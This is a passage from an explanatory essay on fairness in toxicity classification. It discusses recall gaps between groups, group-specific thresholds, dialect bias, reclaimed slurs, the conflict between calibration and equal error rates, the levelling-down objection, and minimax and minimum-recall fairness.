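| Unadjusted classifier | 23.7 points | 62% | 25% | 7.3 points | 75% | 25% |
| Guessed groups, highest accuracy | 2.1 points | 26% | 4% | 2.4 points | 23% | 2% |
| Guessed groups, highest balanced accuracy | 0.4 points | 69% | 32% | 4.8 points | 72% | 23% |
| True groups, highest accuracy | 12.3 points | 27% | 5% | 1.8 points | 16% | 1% |
| True groups, highest balanced accuracy | 20.5 points | 71% | 33% | 4.6 points | 70% | 23% |

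(*OxonFair* doesn't label the true-group results for race, so this assumes the same order as in its other tables.)

Maximizing accuracy with guessed groups closed most of the race gap, but the share of toxic comments the classifier caught fell from 62% to 26%. For religion, recall fell from 75% to 23%. Accuracy still rose, from 72% to 78% for race and from 75% to 89% for religion, because most comments are harmless and the classifier now flagged very few. Anyone who looked only at accuracy and the gap would have seen both improve. Maximizing balanced accuracy with guessed groups closed the race gap and raised overall recall by 7 points, but also raised false positives by 7 points.

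For race, knowing the true groups seemed to make the gap much worse, although it should help. Chance is a likely reason, because the researchers had only 61 toxic comments about Asian people for choosing the thresholds and 25 for testing them. Each test comment therefore changes the group's measured recall by 4 points.

They also tried the method on Polish tweets, grouped by whether a man or a woman wrote them. The gap fell from 21.4 points to between 2.1 and 8.5 with guessed groups, and to between 5.6 and 13.0 with true ones. Because the groups are based on who wrote the tweets, a smaller gap means that the classifier catches more similar shares of the hate written by men and by women, but not that men and women are better protected.

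The method worked better on photographs. Across 14 attributes, such as whether a person wears glasses, the average recall gap between men and women fell from 16.5 to 3.2 points, and accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 92.8%. *OxonFair* suggests that results on text were weaker because gender or religion is probably harder to guess from a short text than gender is from a face, and because the text data have few toxic examples. Using true groups instead of guessed ones brought no reliable improvement, so the paper concludes that the shortage of examples mattered most.

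### Whom does the post concern?

Real posts arrive without group labels, so a system with separate thresholds has to estimate which group each post concerns. *OxonFair* includes a version that averages the thresholds, weighting each by the estimated probability of its group. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 for posts concerning the minority and 1.5 for other posts, a post with an estimated 60% chance of concerning the minority gets a threshold of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.9.

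Part of the recall gap returns when the system misidentifies which group a post is about. Suppose it recognizes 70% of the toxic posts about the minority and applies the majority's threshold to the rest. If its mistakes are unrelated to the posts' toxicity scores, the minority's recall is 0.7 × 69.1% + 0.3 × 30.9% = 57.6%, which leaves a gap of 11.5 points. The real gap could be larger, because abuse that avoids a group's usual name is hard for both the group detector and the toxicity classifier to recognize.

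Many posts also concern several groups. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, give the example of a harmless comment that women and non-white people are at a disadvantage in hiring. The comment's labels name six racial groups. If each group had its own threshold, the operator would need a rule for choosing among them. Using the lowest threshold would give every group at least its intended recall, but it would also wrongly flag more posts that discuss several groups, including many posts about discrimination.

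Gupta and colleagues want the detector to be equally accurate for every group, since mistaking a post about Latino people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse. They train it to minimize

overall error + λ × (sum of squared differences between every two groups' errors)

where λ sets how much equality counts. They chose equal accuracy over equalized odds because the two usually conflict. If a group's share of positive posts is p, then

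accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate)

If two groups have the same recall and false positive rate but different values of p, their accuracy differs unless recall equals one minus the false positive rate. Gupta and colleagues report smaller differences between groups than earlier methods, with similar overall accuracy. They tested only how well their detector identifies targets, so it is unknown how much it would help close a recall gap in toxicity classification.

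### Who is wrongly flagged?

Lower thresholds for posts about a minority affect everyone who writes about that minority, often including its own members. Those members may also write in ways that classifiers already misread.

In an influential early study, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined this for African American English. They used two collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They then trained a classifier on each collection. The results for the smaller one were:

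| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets not labelled offensive that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Offensive or hateful tweets that the classifier called neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |

The classifier was more accurate on African American English even though it wrongly called almost half of the non-offensive tweets offensive. A few of those tweets were labeled "hateful", so the first row isn't quite a false positive rate for harmless tweets. The classifier also caught a larger share of the toxic tweets in that dialect, 98.9% against 92.1%. Raising the threshold for African American English to equalize recall between dialects would also reduce wrongful flags, so it would be fairer to speakers of this dialect.

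Sap and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger collection, where the classifier wrongly labelled 26.0% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in White-aligned English. They also ran the first classifier on tweets from people who had stated their race, and it was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if the writer was African American.

Part of the problem was the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new raters whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 when raters saw only the text, and 0.44 when raters were also told the likely dialect or asked to consider the writer's likely race. The original labels may therefore count some harmless tweets as offensive. If so, the true rate of wrongful flags was higher than the rate in the table.

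These classifiers are old, but the problem persists. *How AI Fails* reports that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, scored posts in African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity, on average, as posts in standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for identity-based hate.

### Reclaimed slurs

Some communities reclaim slurs against them as terms of pride or friendship. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether moderation systems can recognize this. They took 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the uses were reclaimed and the rest derogatory. The test covered four general-purpose language models, four moderation models and Perspective.

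Chance and Chang found poor agreement between the systems and the community. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Over all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, it was below zero for almost every system and 0.04 at best. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only two systems did better, both with a prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

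Changing the instructions for ShieldGemma, another moderation model, had much the same effect as moving a threshold. Chance and Chang added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart, and that it may miss more real abuse. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that the new line may have helped the model distinguish them a little.

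The human raters had to assume that the writer belonged to the community, but the basic prompt didn't give the systems this information, so their task was harder in that respect. Some systems also weren't built for this task. WildGuard, for example, checks requests to chatbots. The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind the best models of late 2026. With only 100 posts per slur, the figures are rough, but a system that flags every reclaimed use is clearly unsuitable for communities that use these words.

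### Why the same community can lose both ways

A classifier that reacts to words more than to what the writer does with them can both miss abuse of a community and wrongly flag its members' posts. It flags a friendly use of a slur because the word usually appears in abuse, and it misses a polite insult that contains no such words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) make this argument in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* and warn that changing a system's sensitivity to fix either error makes the other worse.

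Suppose that in the score model, toxic posts about the minority still average 1, but harmless ones now average 0.5 instead of 0 because many contain dialect or reclaimed words. The majority's recall is 69.1% and its false positive rate is 6.7%.

| Minority's threshold | Minority recall | Minority false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 50.0% |

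At the shared threshold of 1.5, the minority has lower recall and a higher false positive rate. Lowering the minority's threshold to 0.5 equalises recall but flags half of all harmless posts about the minority, while raising it to 2.0 equalises false positives but misses 84% of the abuse. Closing both gaps requires a classifier that is better at ranking abusive posts about the minority above harmless ones.

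How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages on harmful sentences and harmless ones that resemble them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. But only one system had its most wrongful flags and its most missed abuse in the same language. The researchers acknowledge that most evidence on wrongful flags comes from English dialects, while most evidence on missed abuse comes from languages with little training data. Two of the three researchers work for an online safety company. Their results support the claim that systems rely heavily on wording, but give only limited evidence that the two kinds of error usually fall on the same people.

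### Can calibrated scores have equal error rates?

Some operators also want scores to be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70% of posts scored 0.7 are toxic, whichever group they are about. When groups differ in their share of toxic posts, calibration conflicts with treating toxic posts the same across groups and harmless posts the same across groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for scores. They asked for calibration within groups, the same average score for toxic posts in every group, and the same average score for harmless posts in every group. (Their own examples include criminal justice and medicine.) Let p be a group's share of toxic posts, y the average score of its toxic posts and x the average score of its harmless ones. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average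 score has to equal its share of toxic posts:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

Two groups with different values of p can't have the same x and y unless y = 1 and x = 0, which means the classifier never makes a mistake. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the classifier never makes a mistake or the groups have equal shares of toxic posts. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those two cases.

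The same year's controversy over COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, led to a similar result for decisions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from an equation that holds for any classifier:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

In Civil Comments, 28% of comments that refer to homosexual people are toxic, compared with 15% of those that refer to men. If recall is 70% and precision (the toxic share of flagged posts) is 60% for both groups, the false positive rates have to be 18.1% and 8.2%. If recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 10% for both, precision has to be 73% and 55%. Under the equation, a recall gap can therefore be closed while either precision or the false positive rate is also equal, but not both.

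The theorems on the conflict between calibration and equal error rates apply when both requirements concern the same output, either the scores or the decisions. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, describe a common misreading, that calibrated scores can never lead to decisions with equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that calibrated scores can sometimes produce equal error rates at a single threshold.

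With the Civil Comments figures, for example, a system with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate for both groups could score each flagged comment at its group's precision, which is 0.73 for comments about homosexual people and 0.55 for comments about men. It could score each unflagged comment at the proportion of its group's unflagged comments that are toxic, which is 0.11 and 0.06 respectively. These scores are calibrated within each group, and a shared threshold of 0.5 gives both groups the same error rates.

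This works only if the classifier can reach those error rates for both groups, and if the threshold lies between the scores of flagged and unflagged comments in each group. More informative data make that easier. The scores in this example are much less detailed than ordinary scores, and the system has to know each comment's group to assign them. Reich and Vijaykumar note that precision will still differ between the groups, so a flag is stronger evidence of toxicity for one group than for the other.

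### The objection to different rules

Separate thresholds also apply different standards of evidence to the two groups. In the score model, where 10% of posts in each group are toxic, a post that scores exactly 1.5 has a 23% chance of being toxic, whichever group it is about. When the minority's threshold drops to 0.5, the system flags posts about the minority that have only a 10% chance of being toxic, while posts about the majority still need a 23% chance.

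*OxonFair* describes its method as a form of positive discrimination, because it changes scores in response to a protected characteristic, and warns that this may be inappropriate in some settings for legal or ethical reasons. But Hardt and colleagues argue that ignoring the group doesn't work, because other information usually reveals it. In text, the words often reveal it. *OxonFair* adds that other fairness methods may also treat groups differently, but less visibly.

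Moderation also differs from lending or hiring because the threshold can depend on whom a post is about rather than who wrote it. Everyone who writes about a group then faces the same rule, although it may affect the group's own members most. A threshold based on the writer's guessed race or dialect would be harder to defend, even if it would reduce wrongful flags against Black writers, as it would in the tweets that Sap and colleagues studied.

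## Should the aim be a smaller gap or better protection for the worst-served group?

The two aims can lead an operator to choose different classifiers. Suppose the operator is choosing among the systems in cases A to D, with 1,000 toxic posts about the majority group and 100 about the minority group.

| Case | Majority recall | Minority recall | Recall gap | Worst-group recall | Toxic posts caught |
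|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 60% | 860 |
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 75% | 875 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 70% | 970 |
| C | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 70% | 1,020 |
| D | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 60% | 660 |

An operator who wants the smallest gap picks D. One who wants the highest worst-group recall picks A, and one who wants to catch the most abuse picks C.

D has the smallest gap, but it is an odd choice because it achieves this purely by levelling down. Without D, A has both the smallest gap and the highest worst-group recall, and the choice is between A and C. C catches 150 more posts about the majority than A does and five fewer about the minority. An operator who counts posts would therefore prefer A only if each post about the minority had more than 30 times the weight of one about the majority. An operator who compares recalls would need a weight of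 just over three, because C's recall is 15 points higher for the majority and 5 points lower for the minority. This comparison leaves out how many harmless posts each system flags, which may also differ.

### Is equality worth anything if nobody gains?

Philosophers argued about cases like D long before computer scientists did. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, considers the view that inequality is bad in itself. If so, removing it must be good in at least one way, however it happens. It would then be in one way better if everyone who can see went blind, even though this would not help people who are already blind. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. Someone who thinks a recall gap is bad in itself faces the same objection in D, and has to say that letting through 200 more abusive posts is in one way good.

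Egalitarians can answer that equality is only one value among several and that D is worse overall. Parfit replies that the objection denies that levelling down is good in any way. Parfit (2012) adds that a moral theory must be right about which facts make an outcome better, as well as about the overall verdict. Larry Temkin, another philosopher, rejects what he sees as the objection's assumption that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Doran (2001), in *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*, answers that the objection is best understood as resting on a different position.

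Parfit's alternative to egalitarianism is the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares them to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. Likewise, a person who receives a lot of abuse has a strong claim to protection whether or not anyone else receives less. The Priority View gives no reason to choose D. It doesn't settle the choice between A and C, because it doesn't specify how much extra weight the worse off should get.

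The group with the lowest recall is not always the worst off. Someone targeted by 1,000 abusive posts still sees 100 of them if the classifier catches 90%, while someone targeted by 100 sees 40 if it catches only 60%. Under the Priority View, helping the first person would matter more, even though the classifier catches a larger share of the abuse aimed at her.

### How fairness software levels down

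In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell apply the objection to software that equalizes error rates. Developers usually pick the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity. Changing the least confident decisions loses the least accuracy, so this classifier flags more borderline posts about the minority and fewer about the majority. Raising the minority's recall all the way to the majority's original level would reduce accuracy further, because it would mean overturning decisions made with higher confidence.

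Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "strict egalitarianism by default" because developers act as if only equality mattered, usually without having decided that it does. They ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between groups narrowed partly because results got worse for the better-served group.

Their main example is a cancer screening system with lower recall for Black patients. The developer first flags more uncertain cases among Black patients, until the extra false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the developer can close it only by missing more cancers in white patients, which doesn't help Black patients.

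That example assumes that one group's recall can rise without another's falling. This also holds on a site that removes posts automatically, where missing more abuse of the majority does nothing for the minority. But if a fixed number of moderators review the flagged posts, flagging fewer posts about the majority gives them time to review others. The same fall in the majority's recall could therefore be levelling down on one site and redistribution on another.

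As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group's recall, or some other rate, to reach a set level. Making one group worse off does not help meet this requirement. They would accept a loss for one group only if another group could not gain without it.

They demonstrated this on census data with a classifier that gave women fewer positive decisions than men. Enforcing equal rates in the usual way raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. The researchers then raised the women's rate to the same level but left the men's unchanged. This second version was better for men, no worse for women, and more accurate. But a gap remained, so it would score as less fair on a measure of the gap. Raising the women's rate further could close the gap entirely, but with a greater loss of accuracy.

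### What courts have accepted

Courts have sometimes allowed levelling down. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court let the city of Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. In a later case, a pregnant student won a discrimination claim after her school kept her out of an honour society. The school district then withdrew from the programme, so neither she nor anyone else could join.

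Mittelstadt and colleagues connect these outcomes to the emphasis on equal treatment in US equality law. They describe EU law as more complicated, because it gives more weight to improving disadvantaged people's actual opportunities. They also argue that levelling down can be an insult in its own right. Jackson's officials made clear that they would rather have no pools than share them with Black residents.

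Levelling down can sometimes help the disadvantaged group. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly lower a classifier's performance for the majority temporarily, to press a company to improve it for everyone. They acknowledge that levelling down does not create this pressure by itself. None of these cases is about content moderation, so they are poor guides to what a site may lawfully do.

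### A gap target that reduced everyone's access

Meta's advertising system is a real example of levelling down. In 2022 the company settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to change how it delivers housing ads. Its new system compares each gender or racial group's share of an ad's views with its share of all ad views among the people the advertiser is targeting. When the shares differ, the system adjusts the advertiser's bids. The settlement limits the difference but does not stop Meta from meeting the limit by showing the ad to fewer people.

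*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's system for reducing discrimination and one without. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the racial difference in delivery was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. But across all 36 pairs, ads with the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. For a hair product ad, both of the groups compared lost access in four of six pairs.

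Meta could probably have avoided much of this loss. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting each $20 budget equally between separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the vast majority of comparisons, each group saw more of the ads than under Meta's system. The ads were small and ran for only a day, and equal budgets don't guarantee equal delivery. Still, the results show that a system can easily meet a gap target while leaving people worse off. Among other remedies, Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that an ad's total views not fall. A moderation team could likewise require that no group's recall fall.

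### The case for caring about the gap

A gap can be bad because of its effects, even if inequality is not bad in itself. O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that inequality marks some people as inferior, damages their self-respect and lets others dominate them. He thinks an egalitarian could reasonably prefer a society where everyone has a welfare level of 99 to one where half have 100 and half have 150, if that would end servility and exploitation.

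O'Neill applies this only to people who have some relationship with each other, as members of the same discussion site do. If moderators remove 95% of the abuse aimed at men and 70% of the abuse aimed at women, women may conclude that their safety comes second, and other members may learn whom they can insult without consequences. Both could happen even if the site removes more abuse of women than it used to.

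No experiment can settle whether a site owes its members equal protection, but research could test whether members notice a recall gap and whether it affects how they see themselves or treat each other. O'Neill's case is philosophical and includes no measurements from moderation. Members rarely see recall figures, so any effect would have to come through what they notice on the site.

In practice, abusers might also turn to whichever group is less protected. At the start, an abusive post about the minority is twice as likely to get through as one about the majority. In case C, it is six times as likely (30% against 5%). If only 34 of the 1,000 abusive posts about the majority switched to the minority, the minority would see as much abuse as before its recall improved. In case A, it would take 60. Small groups are especially exposed because a small share of the abuse aimed at a large group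 can greatly increase the abuse aimed at them.

Wang and Song's HateCheck test and the audit of commercial services by Hartmann and colleagues both used fixed sets of posts, so they can't show whether abusers switch to other groups. A site could test this by improving recall for one group in some of its communities and having people label random samples of posts in all of them. If abusers switch, abuse of the other groups should rise in the communities with the improved classifier. People who hate one group in particular may not switch.

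The best-supported reason to measure gaps is that they can expose fixable faults. A required minimum recall of 80%, for example, would not have revealed Hy4's weakness on hateful statements about women, because it still caught about 90% of them. On X, the gap between Spanish and German pointed to a shortage of Spanish-speaking reviewers. Mittelstadt and colleagues also support using gaps as a warning, but they object to selecting a classifier by its gaps. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

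### Do these reasons ever justify case D?

They support A much more than D. If the worry is that abusers will switch targets, the relevant measure is how much abuse each group ends up seeing, which a site can estimate directly. Suppose 20 of the 100 abusive posts about the minority come from people who targeted the minority because it was less protected, and that in case D they go back to attacking the majority. The minority then sees eight fewer abusive posts than at the start, and the majority sees 208 more. This is no longer pure levelling down, since the minority gains something, but it is a very poor trade-off.

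The argument about standing doesn't clearly support D either. Under D, members of the minority still see 40 abusive posts, and the site has stopped removing abuse it knows how to catch. Members of the majority may blame the minority for this. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn of such a backlash, although its size in moderation is again an empirical question. O'Neill accepts that equality has to be weighed against other values, so he need not prefer D.

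### Minimax fairness

Minimax fairness puts the worst-served group first. Natalia Martinez and colleagues developed a version for machine learning in 2020, and Emily Diana and colleagues developed another in 2021. Among the available classifiers h, the rule chooses the one with

the smallest value of: maximum over groups g of error(h, g)

If error means the miss rate, protecting the worst-served group means choosing the classifier whose lowest group recall is highest. This choice also needs a limit on wrongful flags, because a classifier could reach perfect recall by flagging every post. If error means the share of all decisions that are wrong, minimizing the worst group's error may not protect recall at all, because most posts are harmless and missed toxic posts add little to the total.

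On its own, the rule considers only the worst-served group, so it ranks B equal to C, and D equal to the starting system. Martinez and colleagues therefore also require Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other available classifier is better for one group and at least as good for all the others. With that condition, C ranks above B, and the starting system ranks above D. A gain for the majority that leaves the minority no worse off then counts as an improvement, even though it widens the gap.

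The rule is less appealing when it lowers the majority's recall. Under it, 76% recall for both groups is better than 95% for the majority and 75% for the minority. With 1,000 toxic posts about the majority and 100 about the minority, few people would accept catching 190 fewer of the first to catch one more of the second.

### Guaranteeing a minimum recall

A required minimum avoids such extreme trade-offs. If every group must have at least 70% recall, A, B and C all qualify, and an operator who wants to catch the most abuse picks C. If the minimum is 75%, only A qualifies, and at 80% none do. The result therefore depends heavily on the minimum chosen. In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2026) treat the choice of minimum as a decision to make separately for each use.

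Their method is for data with very few examples of some groups. It trains several classifiers on different portions of the data and adjusts each one, using the rest of the data, until every group reaches the minimum. The final prediction is the majority vote of the classifiers. This lets the developer use every example for both training and adjustment without testing any classifier on its own training data.

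The vote keeps the guarantee if, among each group's positive cases, the classifiers as a set are more likely to be confidently right than confidently wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues prove that a minimum recall above 50% is enough for this when the classifiers make independent errors. A vote of 21 classifiers with independent errors has a recall of 83% if each has a recall of 60%, but only 17% if each has a recall of 40%. Real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so voting usually changes recall by much less.

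The method offers a weaker guarantee for the gap. Suppose each of the 21 classifiers has a recall of 70% for the majority and 60% for the minority. If their errors are independent, voting raises these to 97% and 83%. Both groups gain more than 20 points, but the gap widens from 10 points to 15.

A minimum that holds on a small sample may fail on new data. To have a probability α of recall above k on new data, the developer should aim for about

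k + z × √(k × (1 − k) × (1/m + 1/n))

where m and n are the numbers of positive cases in the adjustment data and the new data, and z is 1.645 for a probability of 95%. For a minimum of 70% with 60 cases in each, the target is 84%. With 2,000 in each, it is 72%. A toxicity classifier with only a few dozen known abusive posts about a group would need a similar margin, and the higher target would probably mean more wrongful flags.

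Rystrøm and colleagues tested the method on medical images of skin conditions and eyes, not on text. They averaged the best accuracy achieved at each required minimum recall from 50% to 100%. On skin images grouped by skin tone, this average was 67.7% for their method, 57.0% for an ordinary vote and 51.3% for a single ordinary classifier. On skin cancer images grouped by age, the figures were closer, at 71.1%, 69.8% and 65.7%. Their case for minimum recall also relies on a missed disease being much worse than a false alarm. In moderation, where a false alarm can silence someone, it is less obvious that a miss is much worse.

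### Can better classifiers close every gap?

Closing a gap without making anyone worse off may be impossible if the classifier lacks the information it needs. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, separate the disparity that comes from a weak model from the disparity inherent in the data. They ask how accurate the best possible classifier could be, with unlimited data and computing power, if the difference between groups had to stay within a limit α:

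best accuracy(α) = maximum accuracy over all classifiers whose disparity is at most α

Suppose the best possible classifier is 90% accurate with no limit on the gap between groups and 86% accurate when the gap is limited to 2 points. If a developer's classifier meets that limit with 83% accuracy, a better model could recover up to three points of accuracy while still meeting it. The other four points are lost because of the limit itself, and no model that meets it can recover them on these data.

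In experiments on standard tabular data sets, Wang, Gao and colleagues found that the best existing methods came close to the theoretical limit, but that the limit got much worse when one group's records were missing more information than another's. Better training methods can't make up for that, but collecting the missing information might.

Text can have the same problem. Suppose 30 of the 100 toxic posts about a minority have the same wording as 270 harmless ones, perhaps because group members use the phrases as jokes. A classifier that uses only the words can catch the other 70 without any wrongful flags, but to catch the last 30 it has to flag all 270 harmless posts too. It might be able to tell the toxic posts from the harmless ones if it were also given the rest of the conversation.

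Some gaps clearly come from the system rather than the posts. Hy4 had a gap for women, for example, while MiniMax had almost none on the same templates. Gajewska and colleagues tested community agents that removed most of the largest gap on implicit hate with few extra false positives, so most of that gap was avoidable too.

A remaining gap may still be fair if fairness means holding every post to the same standard of evidence. If abuse of the minority is more often ambiguous, more of it will fall below a shared threshold, and the gap will come from differences in the posts rather than from a higher threshold for abuse of the minority.

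But how ambiguous a post is depends partly on the classifier. One that can't distinguish coded insults from harmless posts that resemble them may give every such post a 10% chance of being toxic. That score can be right on average for both demographic groups, and one threshold can apply to everyone, while the minority still gets less protection because of a fault in the classifier. Before defending a gap on these grounds, an operator should check whether a better model, or more of the conversation, would separate the insults from the harmless posts.
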